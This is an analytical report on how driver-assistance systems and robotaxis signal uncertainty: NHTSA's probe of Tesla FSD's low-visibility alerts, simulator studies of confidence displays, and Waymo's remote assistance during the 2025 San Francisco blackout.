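In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact, or both. NHTSA does not state how many crashes fall into each group or how many seconds before impact the alerts came. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This is the most important finding. A late alert on a hazy day does little harm if FSD still tracks every car, but in these crashes the driving software had already failed when the system should have given an alert.

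These findings are about individual crashes. A safety defect in the system is still only suspected, and NHTSA says only that the data "raise concerns". It has not established that an earlier alert would have prevented any of the nine crashes. The crashes also can't be converted into a rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help but would not show how many of those miles were driven in bad visibility.

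Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, though NHTSA does not draw that conclusion. Tesla later analysed the nine crashes and estimated that the update "may have affected" three of them if it had been installed. That could mean that the driver would have been alerted earlier but the car would still have crashed. Tesla's estimate implies that the update would probably have made no difference to the other six.

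In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, but the agency's concern covers the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". Apart from Tesla's estimate, there is little public evidence against the updated version. NHTSA plans to examine six more recent incidents, which may help if Tesla can identify the version each car was running.

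There may be other, uncounted crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Searching the cars' logs for visibility alerts would also miss the monitor's worst failures, because the log contains no alert when the monitor detects nothing. NHTSA does not discuss this bias.

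Separately, NHTSA opened an audit in August 2025 because Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Most of those crashes fell under rules that required a report within one or five days of Tesla learning of them. NHTSA has not published when Tesla learned of the fatal crash, which determines whether Tesla reported it late.

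### From obscured view to driver response

A monitor that detects every dust cloud is useless if it does so at the moment of impact. The July 2026 letter therefore asks Tesla for a chain of time intervals, for each version of the system since 2020 and each kind of obscured view:

1. from the moment the obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it;
2. from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage;
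3. from first detection until the driver gets an alert;
4. from the alert until the system disengages.

The driver's own response comes on top, and NHTSA asks separately for any studies that Tesla has of drivers' reaction times.

At 70 mph, a car covers 31 metres in every second of delay. As an illustration, suppose that the system needs 1 second to recognise a dust cloud and another half second to alert the driver, who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking. Suppose also that the brakes slow the car at 7 m/s², the limit that Uber set for its software. To stop, the car needs

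speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 31.3 × 3 + 31.3² ÷ 14 = 94 + 70 = 164 metres

The car covers more than half of that distance before the driver brakes. The table shows what happens when a stationary vehicle is in the lane and the driver reacts only to the alert.

| Time from alert to the stationary vehicle at 70 mph (seconds) | Distance left at the alert (metres) | Speed at impact (mph) |
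|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 70 |
| 2 | 63 | 62 |
| 3 | 94 | 40 |
| 4 | 125 | None: stops 8 metres short |

On these assumptions, an alert 1 second ahead achieves nothing, and the car still collides if the alert comes less than about 3.7 seconds ahead. If the vehicle ahead is moving at 45 mph, the gap closes at 11 metres a second, so the driver has more time. But drivers often brake when they enter dust or fog, so the vehicle ahead may be slowing just as FSD loses track of it.

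Visibility also limits safe speed. If fog hides everything beyond 100 metres, a driver who watches the road and needs 1.5 seconds to react can stop in time for a stationary vehicle at up to 63 mph. A driver who waits for the alert reacts 1.5 seconds later and can stop in time only at 49 mph or less. NHTSA has asked how far away the cameras can detect an object in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Those distances would let anyone calculate how fast FSD should drive in each condition.

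If FSD disengages as soon as it alerts the driver, nobody controls the car for the 47 metres it travels while the driver reacts, but if it stays engaged, it keeps driving on images it has just classed as inadequate. Slowing down while alerting the driver would reduce both risks. NHTSA asks whether FSD brakes, slows or steers before it disengages.

NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. An average alert time leaves these out. If a monitor recognises nine out of ten dust clouds in half a second each and never recognises the tenth, its average alert time is still only half a second, even though the driver in the tenth cloud gets no warning. Calibration error leaves out missed pedestrians in the same way.

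### A quieter alert

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is looking at the road, or at a phone, can easily miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made the change and whether it studied the effect on drivers' ability to respond. The fatal crash happened the year before, so the change could not have contributed to it, and NHTSA has not linked the change to any of the other crashes.

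Tesla may have had a reasonable motive, since drivers may learn to ignore a chime that sounds for every patch of haze. In its letter, NHTSA also requests a list of every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections of poor visibility, or needless braking because of them, with the counts of correct and missed detections and any trade-offs that Tesla observed. It asks what confidence value triggers each alert and whether the driver can swipe the alert away. If Tesla had raised the confidence threshold to reduce false alarms, then when visibility really was poor, the system would have alerted some drivers later and others not at all.

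### Tesla's position

Tesla has repeatedly told drivers that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, as the Daily Journal's *US to probe Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ system after pedestrian killed* reported when the investigation opened. On this view, a late alert should not cause a crash, because an attentive driver sees the vehicle ahead and brakes without being told. This fairly describes a Level 2 driver's duty, but its weakness as a safety argument is automation complacency, which the crash in Tempe exposed.

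Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that it had a "direct photon-counting" capability, which, in NHTSA's summary of the claim, eliminates camera degradation from glare. If this is true, it is better than any alert, because the car keeps its view of the road. But the summary covers only glare. In fog or dust, much of the light from the car ahead is scattered or absorbed before it reaches the lens, and counting the remaining photons more accurately cannot recover it. For a camera, the uncertainty caused by this lost light is aleatoric, though a radar could reduce it.

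NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, the test results, a list of the cars and software versions that have the capability, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. The agency has also asked whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds of its failsafes because of photon counting. If Tesla had relaxed them expecting clearer images, but the images were no clearer in dust, drivers in dust would get fewer warnings than before.

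Tesla's answers have stayed out of public view. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its marked answers confidential "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own cars and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later set of answers had no public version because Tesla claimed confidentiality for the whole response. Tesla also requested confidentiality for data on 22 crash reports in December 2025 and on 8 in March 2026.

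The July letter set a deadline of 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, alert thresholds and the individual crashes. The request for the time intervals kept its August deadline. By early December 2026, NHTSA appeared to have published none of the answers, and no recall had followed. An engineering analysis could provide the basis for a recall, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026), but NHTSA can also close the case without one.

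Sowetan's *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan* (2025) reported that in May 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla how its planned Austin robotaxis would cope with reduced visibility. A robotaxi has no driver to alert, so if it detects that its cameras are failing, it has to slow down or stop by itself.

### What silence tells a driver

On most days the monitor raises no alert, and the driver learns that no alert means no problem. This is nearly always true. If the cameras are impaired in 1 of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the monitor catches half of those minutes and never raises a false alarm, then the cameras are impaired in only about 1 of every 2,000 minutes without an alert.

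Now the driver turns west at sunset, onto a road where the sun impairs the cameras 30% of the time. If the monitor still catches half of these cases,

chance that the cameras are impaired, given no alert = (0.30 × 0.5) ÷ (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70) = 18%

The monitor's silence has lowered the chance from 30% to 18%. But a driver who relies on months of uneventful trips will put the chance at 1 in 2,000 when it is more than 1 in 6. If the monitor cannot recognise this kind of glare at all, the chance stays at 30% despite the silence.

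Drivers could correct for this if they could tell when the cameras could not see well. Fog gives them a clue because it worsens their own view too. Glare is harder to judge, because a driver with sunglasses and a lowered visor may see the road well while the sun blinds a camera behind the windscreen, and the car may keep steering smoothly. The driver's trust then lacks temporal specificity, as the operator's did in Tempe.

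NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) raised this problem early, suggesting that drivers may not know they are responsible for choosing the conditions in which to use FSD. The agency also asked how each alert manages the "conveyed confidence of the system", a good term for what a driver infers when the car keeps driving without an alert. By July 2026, NHTSA was more specific, saying that reports of the nine crashes indicated that the drivers "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene. This is still a suspicion, and the public documents contain no interviews with the drivers.

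### The name Full Self-Driving

Before drivers have used a system, they judge what it can do from its name and advertising. NHTSA told Tesla in May 2024 that its public statements conflicted with its owner's manuals by implying that its cars could drive themselves, and asked it to "revisit its communications", Krisher reported in *US agency says Tesla’s public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*. Critics call the system's name a misnomer that has lulled drivers into handing over full control, according to The Independent.

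In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA lists 15 examples of Tesla's marketing and Musk's posts, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. Two are directly relevant to the cameras. Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post whose video said that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed either statement would have good reason to take the lack of a warning in fog as a sign that the system was working properly. In another example, a user asked whether drivers could text while using FSD, and Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". That is hard to reconcile with Tesla's position that drivers must always be ready to intervene. Still, NHTSA has published no evidence that FSD's name or the posts influenced any of the nine drivers.

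Tesla has dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe. Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading in October 2026 because the system does not take over the full driving task and the driver must pay attention at all times. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla had offered in September to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", and that Germany is now backing Tesla's bid for approval across the EU.

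The new name may lower drivers' overall trust in the car to a more suitable level, but they still need a timely alert to know when to trust it less. Tesla's marketing has also barely changed. Lambert found that Tesla still promises on its German page that the car will drive "almost anywhere" under supervision, and that the page ends with a section headed "The future is autonomous". In the United States, where all nine crashes happened, Tesla still sells the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for $99 a month.

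## Experiments that show drivers how sure the car is

Tesla's drivers see either an alert or nothing. A car could instead show a running estimate of how well it is handling current conditions, so that drivers look up when the estimate worsens instead of waiting for an alert. Researchers have tested such displays since at least 2013, mostly in driving simulators and often with only a few dozen people. They have used the results to support three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that the displays make people trust the car more, that they make trust match what the car can do, and that they make takeovers safer.

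### How researchers measure a takeover

The simplest measure is the time between the takeover request and the driver's first action on the wheel or pedals. It can mislead, because a driver can grab the wheel within a second and still swerve into the next lane. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) therefore separates reaction time from takeover quality, and distinguishes the driver's own judgment of that quality from the simulator data.

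One common measure of quality is time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car moving at 30 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 60 metres away has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Researchers often report the shortest time to collision during the takeover, which shows how close the driver came to a crash. They also record sideways acceleration, because a high value means a violent swerve.

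Situation awareness is a driver's understanding of what is around the car and what will happen next. To test it, researchers can freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask where the other vehicles are. They usually measure trust with a questionnaire, or with a single question repeated during the drive.

### Two early experiments with opposite effects on trust

Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs*, tested 59 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. For some of them, a row of seven bars in the instrument panel showed how certain the car was of its own ability. These drivers spent more time looking away from the road than the others, yet took over faster when they had to. They also trusted the car less.

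Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, used a simpler display, a drawing of an uncertain face that appeared in unclear situations. They also varied how reliable the car was and gave drivers other tasks during the drive. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision. They also seemed to have better situation awareness and understood better that the car could fail, but they rated their trust higher than the other drivers.

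Takeovers improved in both experiments, although trust fell in one and rose in the other, so the level of trust did not predict how safely people took over. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, suggest that Helldin's bars lowered trust because they did not show what was causing the uncertainty. But Beller's face did not show the cause either, and trust rose. Another possible reason for the difference is that the bars were always visible, while the face appeared only when the car was near its limits, so drivers could take its absence as reassurance. The snow in Helldin's experiment may also have justified lower trust.

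### A heartbeat that follows the fog

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, measured trust, attention and takeovers together. They sat 34 people in a stationary mock-up of a Land Rover, which "drove" them along a simulated British motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes. Fog limited the view to one of four distances, from about 1,000 metres down to 91. Half of the drivers had an animated heartbeat in the instrument panel, with its rate in beats per minute. The rate depended only on the fog:

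heart rate = 50 + 90 × (1,006 − visibility in metres) ÷ 915

The four distances therefore gave rates of 50, 80, 110 and 140. The panel turned red for half a second whenever the rate rose. All the drivers also searched for a target among similar shapes on a tablet. This task represented the reading or phone use that a Level 3 car allows.

Near the end, in the thickest fog, the car came up behind a stopped vehicle while another car was passing on the right. The automated car issued a takeover request 7 seconds before it would have hit the stopped vehicle. At 70 mph that is 219 metres, more than twice as far as anyone could see, so drivers who responded promptly had to act before they could see the stopped vehicle.

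| Average during the takeover | With display | Without display | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest time to collision (seconds) | 2.77 | 1.64 | Yes |
| Strongest sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 1.64 | 2.45 | Yes |
| Time to first response (seconds) | 2.09 | 2.36 | No |

Drivers with the display did not respond clearly faster, but they drove more safely and smoothly afterward. This may be because they were already watching the road more. Eye tracking showed that when the fog thickened for the last 40 seconds before the request, they raised the share of time they spent looking at the road by 22 percentage points and cut their time looking at the tablet by about as much. Drivers without the display did not significantly change where they looked. When the researchers froze the simulation in a similar traffic situation halfway through the drive, drivers with the display also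 answered more questions about it correctly.

The experimenter periodically asked drivers what percentage they trusted the car to drive safely. Trust rose and fell with visibility among drivers who had the display, but not among the others, even though they could see the same fog through the windscreen. In Lee and See's terms, the display gave trust more resolution and temporal specificity. Drivers also completed about 0.6 more search tasks a minute for every additional 10 points of trust.

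Kunze's instrument-panel display took effort to use. Before the takeover request, drivers looked at it 12% of the time. They completed fewer search tasks than the other group even in clear air, when the heartbeat was calmest. They also reported greater effort and particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. Helldin's drivers, by contrast, had used their display to look away from the road more.

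Kunze and colleagues had only 17 people in each group, so their estimates are imprecise. Based on the published statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in time to collision is roughly 0.1 to 2.1 seconds, so the true benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. They tested four measures of the takeover, and only the difference in sideways acceleration would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

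Only one group had a panel that flashed red as conditions worsened, and any signal that made people look up might have helped as much, even if it didn't convey uncertainty. However, Kunze and colleagues found that trust and work on the tablet changed gradually across the four levels, which a plain reminder would not explain. A third group with a reminder to watch the road would help to settle this.

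### Sound, vibration and pictures on the windscreen

If the main problem with the heartbeat was that drivers had to look at it, a display they can hear or feel should work better. *Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving* (2023) compared a visual display, sound, vibration and no display, with 34 people in virtual reality. Sound and vibration improved trust, the feeling of safety and the overall experience. When the car communicated its confidence, drivers also interacted less with their other task in critical situations. This second result is better evidence that the display worked as intended, because drivers changed their behavior when it mattered. Visual displays have a more mixed record. According to Jansen and colleagues, Peintner and colleagues found in 2022 that both bars and percentages lowered trust and lengthened interactions compared with no display.

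Other visual displays appear over the view of the road, so the driver can see what the uncertainty is about without looking down. Doula, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Handle the Truth?*, designed windscreen displays showing how uncertain a path-planning neural network was about waypoints, the situation and the path, and tested them on 20 people in virtual reality. People were less engaged in the drive without an uncertainty display. Showing situation and path uncertainty together gave higher engagement and trust, at an acceptable mental load. Engagement is useful if it means the driver is ready to take over. But 20 people are too few to rank several combinations with much confidence, and higher trust is an improvement only if the car is reliable enough to justify it.

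A car can also wait to show its uncertainty until just before a takeover. *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and L. Kunze, 2025) tested an alert that comes before the takeover request. In an online simulation with 60 people, the alert improved participants' ratings of how much notice they had, how prepared they felt and how effective the warning was. They also understood the reason for the request better. Fatigue, stress and differences in trust had less influence when people got the early alert. The alert made switching tasks only slightly easier, and heavily distracted people still found it hard.

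Most of these results are ratings, and a driver who feels prepared may still not steer safely around a stopped car. Different measures of a takeover can also give different results. In the heartbeat study, the display group's takeovers were safer but did not start significantly sooner. Researchers are still studying how and when to give early warnings. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), for example, explores reminders that combine sound with smell.

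### Confidence shown to pedestrians

Pedestrians also depend on the car's judgement, but they cannot see its instrument panel. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 26 people cross a virtual street at night in front of a driverless car. In two conditions, the car braked smoothly and a screen on its front read "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%. In the other two, the car showed no number but braked, sped up a little and braked again, more abruptly when its confidence was low. The car always stopped and projected a green crossing onto the road, but the participants did not know in advance that it would.

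People felt safer and trusted the car more when it showed a number than when it hesitated, and more at high confidence than at low. Luo and colleagues conclude that showing confidence explicitly can raise trust. But every condition conveyed confidence in some way. Without a car that braked smoothly and showed no number, we can't tell whether the number raised trust or the jerky braking lowered it. The jerky braking seems likely to explain at least part of the difference, because the car appeared more confident with "20%" on its screen than when it hesitated.

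Many people did not know what the number meant. Four thought it was the battery level, and another at first thought the screen was an advertisement. The researchers meant it to show how confident the car was that it had recognised the person's wish to cross. A pedestrian could easily read it as the chance that the car would stop, which would make even 95% alarming because the car would fail to stop at one crossing in 20. One participant found 95% too low, and some said they would wait for 100%. No accurate estimate reaches 100%, so these people could be left waiting at the kerb even if the car almost always yields.

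The numbers were also invented. The car labeled "20%" stopped just as reliably as the car labeled "90%", so lower trust in it was a sensible reaction to the label but did not reflect how the car behaved. One participant asked for something simpler: "All I need to know is whether I can cross." A pedestrian has only a few seconds to decide, while a car's planner can weigh a probability against the harm a mistake could cause many times a second. It may therefore be better to use the same uncertainty estimate to control a plain signal that the car is stopping, shown only when the car is sure.

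### When trust rises and the car stays the same

Suppose drivers rate their trust in each of two cars at 70%, although one car is much more reliable than the other. One display raises both ratings to 80%. Another raises trust in the more reliable car to 85% and lowers trust in the other to 50%. The second display reduces average trust to 67.5%, but trust now matches capability much better. An experiment with only one car, or one level of performance, cannot distinguish these displays and will tend to make the first look better.

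In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) showed 238 people a nearly seven-minute video of a real drive and described the car as automated. Lines on the road marked the car's own planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both or neither. The lines changed from blue for high certainty to red for low certainty. People who saw the car's own path trusted the car more, with an average of 3.71 out of 5 against 3.41 for those who didn't. People who saw the predicted paths of other vehicles rated the car's braking and steering higher. Their average rating for braking and acceleration was 5.67 out of 7, against 5.24 for those who didn't see these paths.

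But Colley and colleagues had driven the car by hand, to leave the computer free for recording, and calculated the paths afterwards. Everyone watched the same human driving, yet the lines changed people's opinion of it. They also hid some of the predictor's uncertainty. The predictor produced six possible paths for each vehicle, with a probability for each, but to avoid clutter the video showed only the most likely one. A driver would therefore see a single coloured line even for a car that was equally likely to turn or go straight on.

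An earlier online experiment in the same paper, with 280 people and a two-minute simulated drive, compared 12 ways of drawing the lines with a version without lines. None of the 12 significantly changed trust, perceived safety or mental workload. The researchers write in the abstract that colour conveys uncertainty best, but their results showed no clear best design, and they chose coloured lines for the second experiment partly because of earlier work. They also write in the abstract that the predicted paths improved perceived safety, but that difference was not statistically significant.

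Showing a model's mistakes can lower people's opinion of the car, which may be appropriate. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning* (2022), Colley, Rädler and colleagues tested displays of what a car had detected, what it expected people to do and what it planned to do. The 216 participants rated the predictions worst, and those who disliked a display also rated the car's abilities lower. The researchers still saw signs of overtrust.

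Jansen and colleagues tested whether repeated exposure helps by showing 50 people two eight-minute videos a day for three days, as if they were commuting to and from work. Coloured overlays marked the vehicles, people and signs that real neural networks had detected, and icons above pedestrians showed whether the software predicted they would cross. The overlays included the networks' errors, such as objects with the wrong colour and icons in the wrong place. Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third.

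The networks were no better on the third day than on the first. People may have learned that the errors were mostly harmless, in which case their first impression was too harsh, or they may have stopped noticing the errors. The study had no group without the overlays, so trust could also have risen because people watched six trips in which nothing went wrong. Jansen and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study in which trust stayed stable over five days without an uncertainty display, which is weak evidence against that last explanation.

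In Kunze's experiment, drivers' trust fell in fog, which looks appropriate because fog degrades sensors. But the simulated car drove equally well at every level of fog until its one failure, so the drivers had no evidence that the heartbeat was right. Beller's experiment is stronger in this respect because the car's reliability did vary. Colley and colleagues say of their own study that testing whether trust is appropriate requires measuring what the car can do and comparing different levels of that ability.

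### When the display is wrong

Kunze's heartbeat measured the simulated fog exactly rather than really estimating uncertainty. The only failure came when the heart rate was at its maximum, so no driver saw a calm heartbeat just before the car failed. Real uncertainty estimates can stay low when a system is likely to fail. In glare, the confidence of one vision-language model that Mammen and colleagues tested apparently stayed the same while its accuracy fell, so a display connected to it would have looked calm.

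A display that people believe could then be worse than none. As an illustration, suppose that drivers without a display watch the road half of the time. Drivers with one watch the road 90% of the time when it warns them and 30% when it is calm. If the display warns before a share s of failures, then

chance that the driver is watching when the car fails = 0.9 × s + 0.3 × (1 − s)

The chance is 84% when the display warns before nine failures in ten, and 60% when it warns before half of them, which is still better than without a display. It drops to 42% when the display warns before only one in five. The break-even point is one failure in three. Helldin's drivers used their display in roughly this way, since they looked away more overall, so their benefit depended on the bars being right. Kunze's drivers faced less of this risk because they did less on the tablet even when the heartbeat was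 calm.

Researchers could make the display of the car's confidence wrong on purpose in some drives, to find out how many errors it can make before drivers are safer without it. Developers need to know this before putting such a display in a car.

The length of the drives matters too. Kunze's participants practised for 30 to 40 minutes, including several emergency manoeuvres, were told that the car could fail, and then drove for 20 minutes. They had good reason to expect a failure, unlike Vasquez after dozens of routine trips in Tempe. Kunze and colleagues included only one failure per person because repeated failures would be unrealistic, and they admit that even one in 20 minutes is far too many.

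*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites studies in real vehicles in which displays of the detected situation and the planned path improved usefulness and user experience. These results reflect passengers' opinions of the displays and don't show whether the displays help anyone take over from a failing car. Colley and colleagues cite research at an intersection in which a monitor reproduced most, but not all, of the effects seen in an actual vehicle. Online videos may therefore be a fair guide to how people feel about a display, but they can't show how people steer, because viewers have no steering wheel.

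### The cry-wolf effect

A display can also warn too often. When warnings keep coming and nothing happens, people respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Ordinary learning is enough to produce it. Suppose a driver estimates the chance that the next alarm is real as

(real alarms so far + 1) ÷ (all alarms so far + 2)

The driver's estimate of the chance that an alarm is real starts at 50%. It falls to 17% after four false alarms in a row and to 5% after 18. With a runtime monitor whose alarms are real less than 1% of the time, as in the earlier example, the estimate would eventually settle, correctly, near 1%.

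The driver's trust in the alarm would then be appropriate, but ignoring the alarm would still be a mistake under the earlier cost rule. Few people will apply that rule after fifty false alarms have made them put down a book and grab the wheel. More accurate trust would not solve this problem, because the driver already knows how unreliable the alarm is.

Single false alarms seem to do limited damage to trust. In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019), people's trust fell within 10 seconds of a false alarm in 25% of cases and rose in 18.5%. False alarms late in the drive preceded a fall slightly more often than early ones (28% against 22%), but they also preceded a rise more often. Trust also changes for other reasons, so these figures do not show how much of the change the alarms caused. Failing to give an alarm hurt trust more than giving one did, so a developer who suppresses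 alarms to avoid false ones may reduce trust more than the false alarms would have.

Longer runs of false alarms are a more realistic test. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) and *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023) used a sequence of eight events. For one group, all eight takeover requests were genuine. For another, the second, third, fifth and sixth were false alarms, and for a third group the car missed those four events. The researchers chose this design to produce different levels of trust, because earlier studies had found that false alarms and misses both lower it. But half of the requests in the false-alarm group were still genuine, a much higher share than a monitor would achieve on an ordinary road if it raised a false alarm in 1% of safe windows.

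Trust ratings also measure the cry-wolf effect only indirectly, because the effect concerns what people do. A driver may rate the car's alarms poorly and still respond to each one because looking up is easy, or may rate the car highly and ignore a chime that has never signaled a real problem. Response times over dozens of alarms, most of them false, would be more direct evidence.

One way to limit the effect is to match the warning to the cost of responding. Suppose that a glance at the road costs 1, a full takeover costs 20 because it interrupts whatever the driver was doing, and a missed failure costs 1,000. If either response would prevent the failure, then by the same rule

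threshold for asking for a glance = 1 ÷ 1,001 = 0.1%

threshold for asking for a takeover = 20 ÷ 1,020 = 2%

A glance prevents a failure only if the driver acts in time, so the threshold for requesting one should be somewhat higher. Still, a car with two stages of alerts can ask for attention early and often, and reserve the takeover request for stronger evidence. The preparatory alert that Tekkesinoglu and Kunze tested works in two stages, and a display with several levels, such as the heartbeat, allows a similar range of responses.

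Repeatedly glancing at a display takes effort, and the drivers shown a heartbeat spent 12% of their time watching it. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep this up for long periods, particularly in a car that performs safely. They also cite research in which people who monitored a visual uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it.

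## Driverless taxis that ask people for help

When a robotaxi's software is uncertain, the car can resolve the problem without help, stop, or request help from a person elsewhere. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, employs remote assistance staff to answer these requests. Requesting help is a form of deferral, but the car may block a road while it waits.

Asking a person for help works only if the car recognises that it is unsure, the person can see enough to judge the situation better than the car, and the answer comes before waiting becomes dangerous. Waymo's service has fallen short on all three conditions since the autumn of 2025.

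### How a car asks

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones, where the car may ask a remote worker which lane the cones close. The worker can watch and rewind live video from the car's outside cameras and see a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The worker can also tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The car checks the proposal against its own sensors and may delay or refuse it.

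Waymo gave more detail in a 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had written to seven companies about remote assistance. Each request goes to an available worker with the right certification, who returns to a shared pool after answering rather than watching over a particular car. A car may ask for help as an extra check even when it could confidently proceed, and it usually resolves the matter before the worker replies. A low threshold for asking makes sense as long as answers are quick and take little effort, for the same reason that a glance was preferable to a full takeover.

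Waymo's staff cannot drive the cars. They can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 Waymo had used this tool only in training. Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive a robotaxi remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

### What the companies disclose

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of its remote workers are in the Philippines and the rest are in the United States. The fleet has since grown, and a June recall covered nearly 4,000 vehicles after cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites, according to Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026).

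*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, but said that requests per mile had fallen over time. The staffing figure is little help in estimating the rate. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 workers can give 8,400 answers an hour, enough for each of 3,000 cars to ask about every 21 minutes.

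Waymo says a car gets its answer in "a matter of seconds" on average. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and Waymo's American centres, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. Markey's office considers such delays a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But Waymo's workers are not driving, and they take much longer to look and reply than the signal takes to travel. The average response time also doesn't reflect the worst evenings, when an answer may take minutes.

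### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases a car asks a worker to confirm that it can go and waits for the reply.

Waymo (2026) described the evening in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for help rose well above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars stopped at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

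The Voice of San Francisco reported that Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour, later blamed the scale of the blackout and the software's "cautious approach" to fully dark signals. The sun set just before 5 p.m. that day, so unlit signals may also have been harder for the cars to recognise, though Waymo has not given this as a cause.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so the total does not measure the effect of the dark signals alone. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) seems to confuse stops with cars when it describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

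Even so, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

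### When every car is unsure at once

On an ordinary day, cars become unsure for unrelated reasons. One meets strange cones while another meets a badly parked truck. As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 cars each ask a question once every two hours, and that each answer takes a worker 30 seconds:

workers busy = cars × questions per car per hour × hours per answer

= 1,000 × 0.5 × (30 ÷ 3,600) = about 4

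If the questions arrive at random, more than ten will overlap only about 0.4% of the time, so ten workers are almost always enough.

Now the power fails, and each car asks every two minutes. It drives for 90 seconds, then waits 30 seconds for an answer:

workers busy = 1,000 × 30 × (30 ÷ 3,600) = 250

If the company has only 70 workers, they give 140 answers a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets one about every 7.1 minutes. A car drives for 1.5 of those minutes and stands still for the other 5.6, so about 790 cars are stationary at any moment.

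Every car in this example may be right to be unsure, and its confidence scores may be perfectly calibrated. The fleet still gets stuck because all the cars run the same software and meet the same problem. Neither testing one car at a time nor measuring the average number of requests for help per mile would reveal this.

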